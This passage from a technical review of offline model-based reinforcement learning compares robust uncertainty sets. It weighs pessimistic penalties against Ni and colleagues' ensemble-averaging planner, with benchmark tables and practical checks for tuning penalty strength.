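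The type of set determines which changes the planner accounts for. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses four types. Total variation limits how much probability can move, and Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves. The KL and chi-square divergences limit how much the probabilities can change relative to their estimates, so neither allows a next state that has zero probability under the estimated model.

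The next table applies a radius of 0.1 to an action that leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The distance between these states is 1. The last column adds a crash state worth −10, which is at a distance of 5 from both and has zero probability under the estimated model.

| Set | Lowest value | Lowest value if a crash exists |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | −0.80 |
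| Wasserstein | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Chi-square | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| KL | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The KL set looks the most cautious until the crash appears, but it doesn't protect against it. Guarding against events missing from the data therefore requires one of the other kinds of set. Cui and colleagues compared their algorithm with RFQI, which uses a total-variation set and did poorly on two tasks even without any alteration. They suspect that RFQI's base algorithm did not suit their data, so we can't tell from this comparison which set is better.

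Huang and colleagues' work is theoretical. Their guarantees require both fresh data from the current policy in every round and an offline dataset that covers every policy the algorithm tries, so they do not apply to a planner with only a fixed dataset. The coverage guarantee requires much less.

### The case for averaging over models

Ni and colleagues argue that pessimism is the wrong default. Their planner maximises the average return over an ensemble of models, and its policy uses the history of the current episode so that the agent can learn which model is right as it acts.

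Their example uses two slot-machine arms, one with a known success rate of 0.5 and one that nobody has pulled. With a large enough penalty, an agent pulls the known arm in all 100 rounds and gets about 50 successes. Another agent tries the unknown arm ten times and then keeps to whichever arm looks better. If the unknown arm's success rate is 0.2, the second agent gets about 3 fewer successes than the first. If the rate is 0.8, it gets about 30 more, provided the ten pulls identify the better arm. Trying unknown actions is more attractive when the data are poor, because the recorded actions are then easier to beat. The argument assumes that a bad trial does no lasting harm and that enough of the episode remains after a good one to benefit from it.

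Ni and colleagues also prove that the averaging policy beats the pessimistic one on some datasets. Their measure of coverage averages over models, so one implausible model with terrible coverage does not ruin it. But like the bound for a single learned model, their bound requires the data to cover both the comparison policy and the policy the planner chooses, and pessimism removes the second requirement.

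Without a penalty, a planner needs another way to limit overestimated values. Most planners simulate a few steps, add up the predicted rewards, and use a learned estimate for the value of everything afterwards. Most of the overestimation comes from that estimate, which has a weight of γ^H after H steps. For γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. Ni and colleagues therefore simulate long trajectories, typically of 64 to 512 steps, and stop when the ensemble's disagreement is higher than it is anywhere in the data. This still limits reliance on the model where it may be wrong, but doesn't assume that unknown outcomes are bad.

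The long trajectories were essential. When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold so that most trajectories lasted 1 to 10 steps, the average score on the 12 robot datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above what the policies earned.

The method had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only 3 of these leads were statistically significant. The best pessimistic method had a higher average than it did on every group of tasks.

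| Tasks | Ni and colleagues | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL running robots, narrower data, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit robot hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| AntMaze, a walking robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The results depend heavily on the type of data. Ni and colleagues' method was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. It scored 34.1 on Walker2d random, where the best earlier method scored 27.9, but only 54.2 on Hopper medium, where the pessimistic MoMo scored 110.8. In the two largest mazes it scored almost zero, while LEQ scored about 60. This pattern fits the theory fairly well, because narrow data contain little information about most actions,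 which makes the average of the ensemble's predictions unreliable.

They also added a penalty to their own method and varied its strength λ, which is cleaner than comparing scores from different papers. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out datasets where the method scored about zero.

| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
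| NeoRL running robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A light penalty makes no difference on the D4RL robot tasks, and any penalty hurts on average elsewhere. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose scores fell on every dataset when they removed the worst-case choice. Their algorithm may have relied heavily on that choice to restrain exaggerated values, although it also caps its estimates, whereas Ni and colleagues restrained them with long trajectories. The maze results also suggest that different forms of pessimism can have different effects, since a penalty ruined this method's performance on the task where LEQ, another pessimistic method, did best.

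The results support the method more than they support the Bayesian argument for it. If the gains came from learning during the episode, removing the agent's memory should have lowered scores sharply. It did in the mazes, where the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. But the average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on the D4RL robots, and it rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on the NeoRL robots. So for most of the running tasks, the benefit comes from long trajectories and a good ensemble, and hardly at all from adapting during the episode.

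### Telling whether the penalty is too strong or too weak

The best penalty strength varies between datasets. On Hopper medium, Ni and colleagues' method scored 54.2 without a penalty, 105.8 with λ = 0.2 and 64.8 with λ = 5. On HalfCheetah random, every increase in λ lowered the score, from 37.0 to 1.2. Ni and colleagues found the best settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, and the methods they compare theirs with were tuned the same way. A practitioner who has only the data cannot do this and should expect lower scores than those in the tables.

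Overestimated values are the clearest sign that a penalty is too weak. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so an estimate of 300 must be wrong. Lin and colleagues clip their estimates at this limit. Clipping stabilizes training but hides the overestimates, so logging the values before clipping is useful.

A finer test uses the policy that collected the data, because its return is known. A practitioner can hold out some trajectories, predict the policy's return with the penalty included, and compare the prediction with their actual return. If the prediction is too high by more than sampling error, the penalty is too weak even where data are plentiful. If it is far too low, the penalty is lowering the prediction for uncertainty that the data have already resolved.

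A planner's choices can also show that its penalty is too strong. Suppose a2 has reached s2 in 3,000 of 10,000 trials and c is 0.2. Every model in the L1 ball has q of at least 0.27, which is above c, so even a strict pessimist should play a2. A planner that stays on the ring road must be subtracting at least 0.1 from the estimate of 0.3, which is uncertain by only about 0.03.

Sometimes the penalty has a suitable strength but is applied in the wrong places. A practitioner can check for this by comparing the ensemble's disagreement with its actual errors on held-out trajectories. In 5 of 18 such tests by Ni and colleagues, the rank correlation between the two was below 0.6. When the correlation is low, changing λ mostly trades one kind of mistake for another, and a better measure of uncertainty helps more than further tuning.

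These checks cover only the kinds of situation that the data contain. In other situations, it helps to train policies with several values of λ and compare their actions. The choice of λ does not matter where the policies agree. If they disagree about an action that nobody has recorded, the practitioner cannot tell from the data which policy is right, and has to decide whether a failed trial would be acceptable. Where a failed trial could injure someone, Ni and colleagues themselves suggest putting the penalty back.
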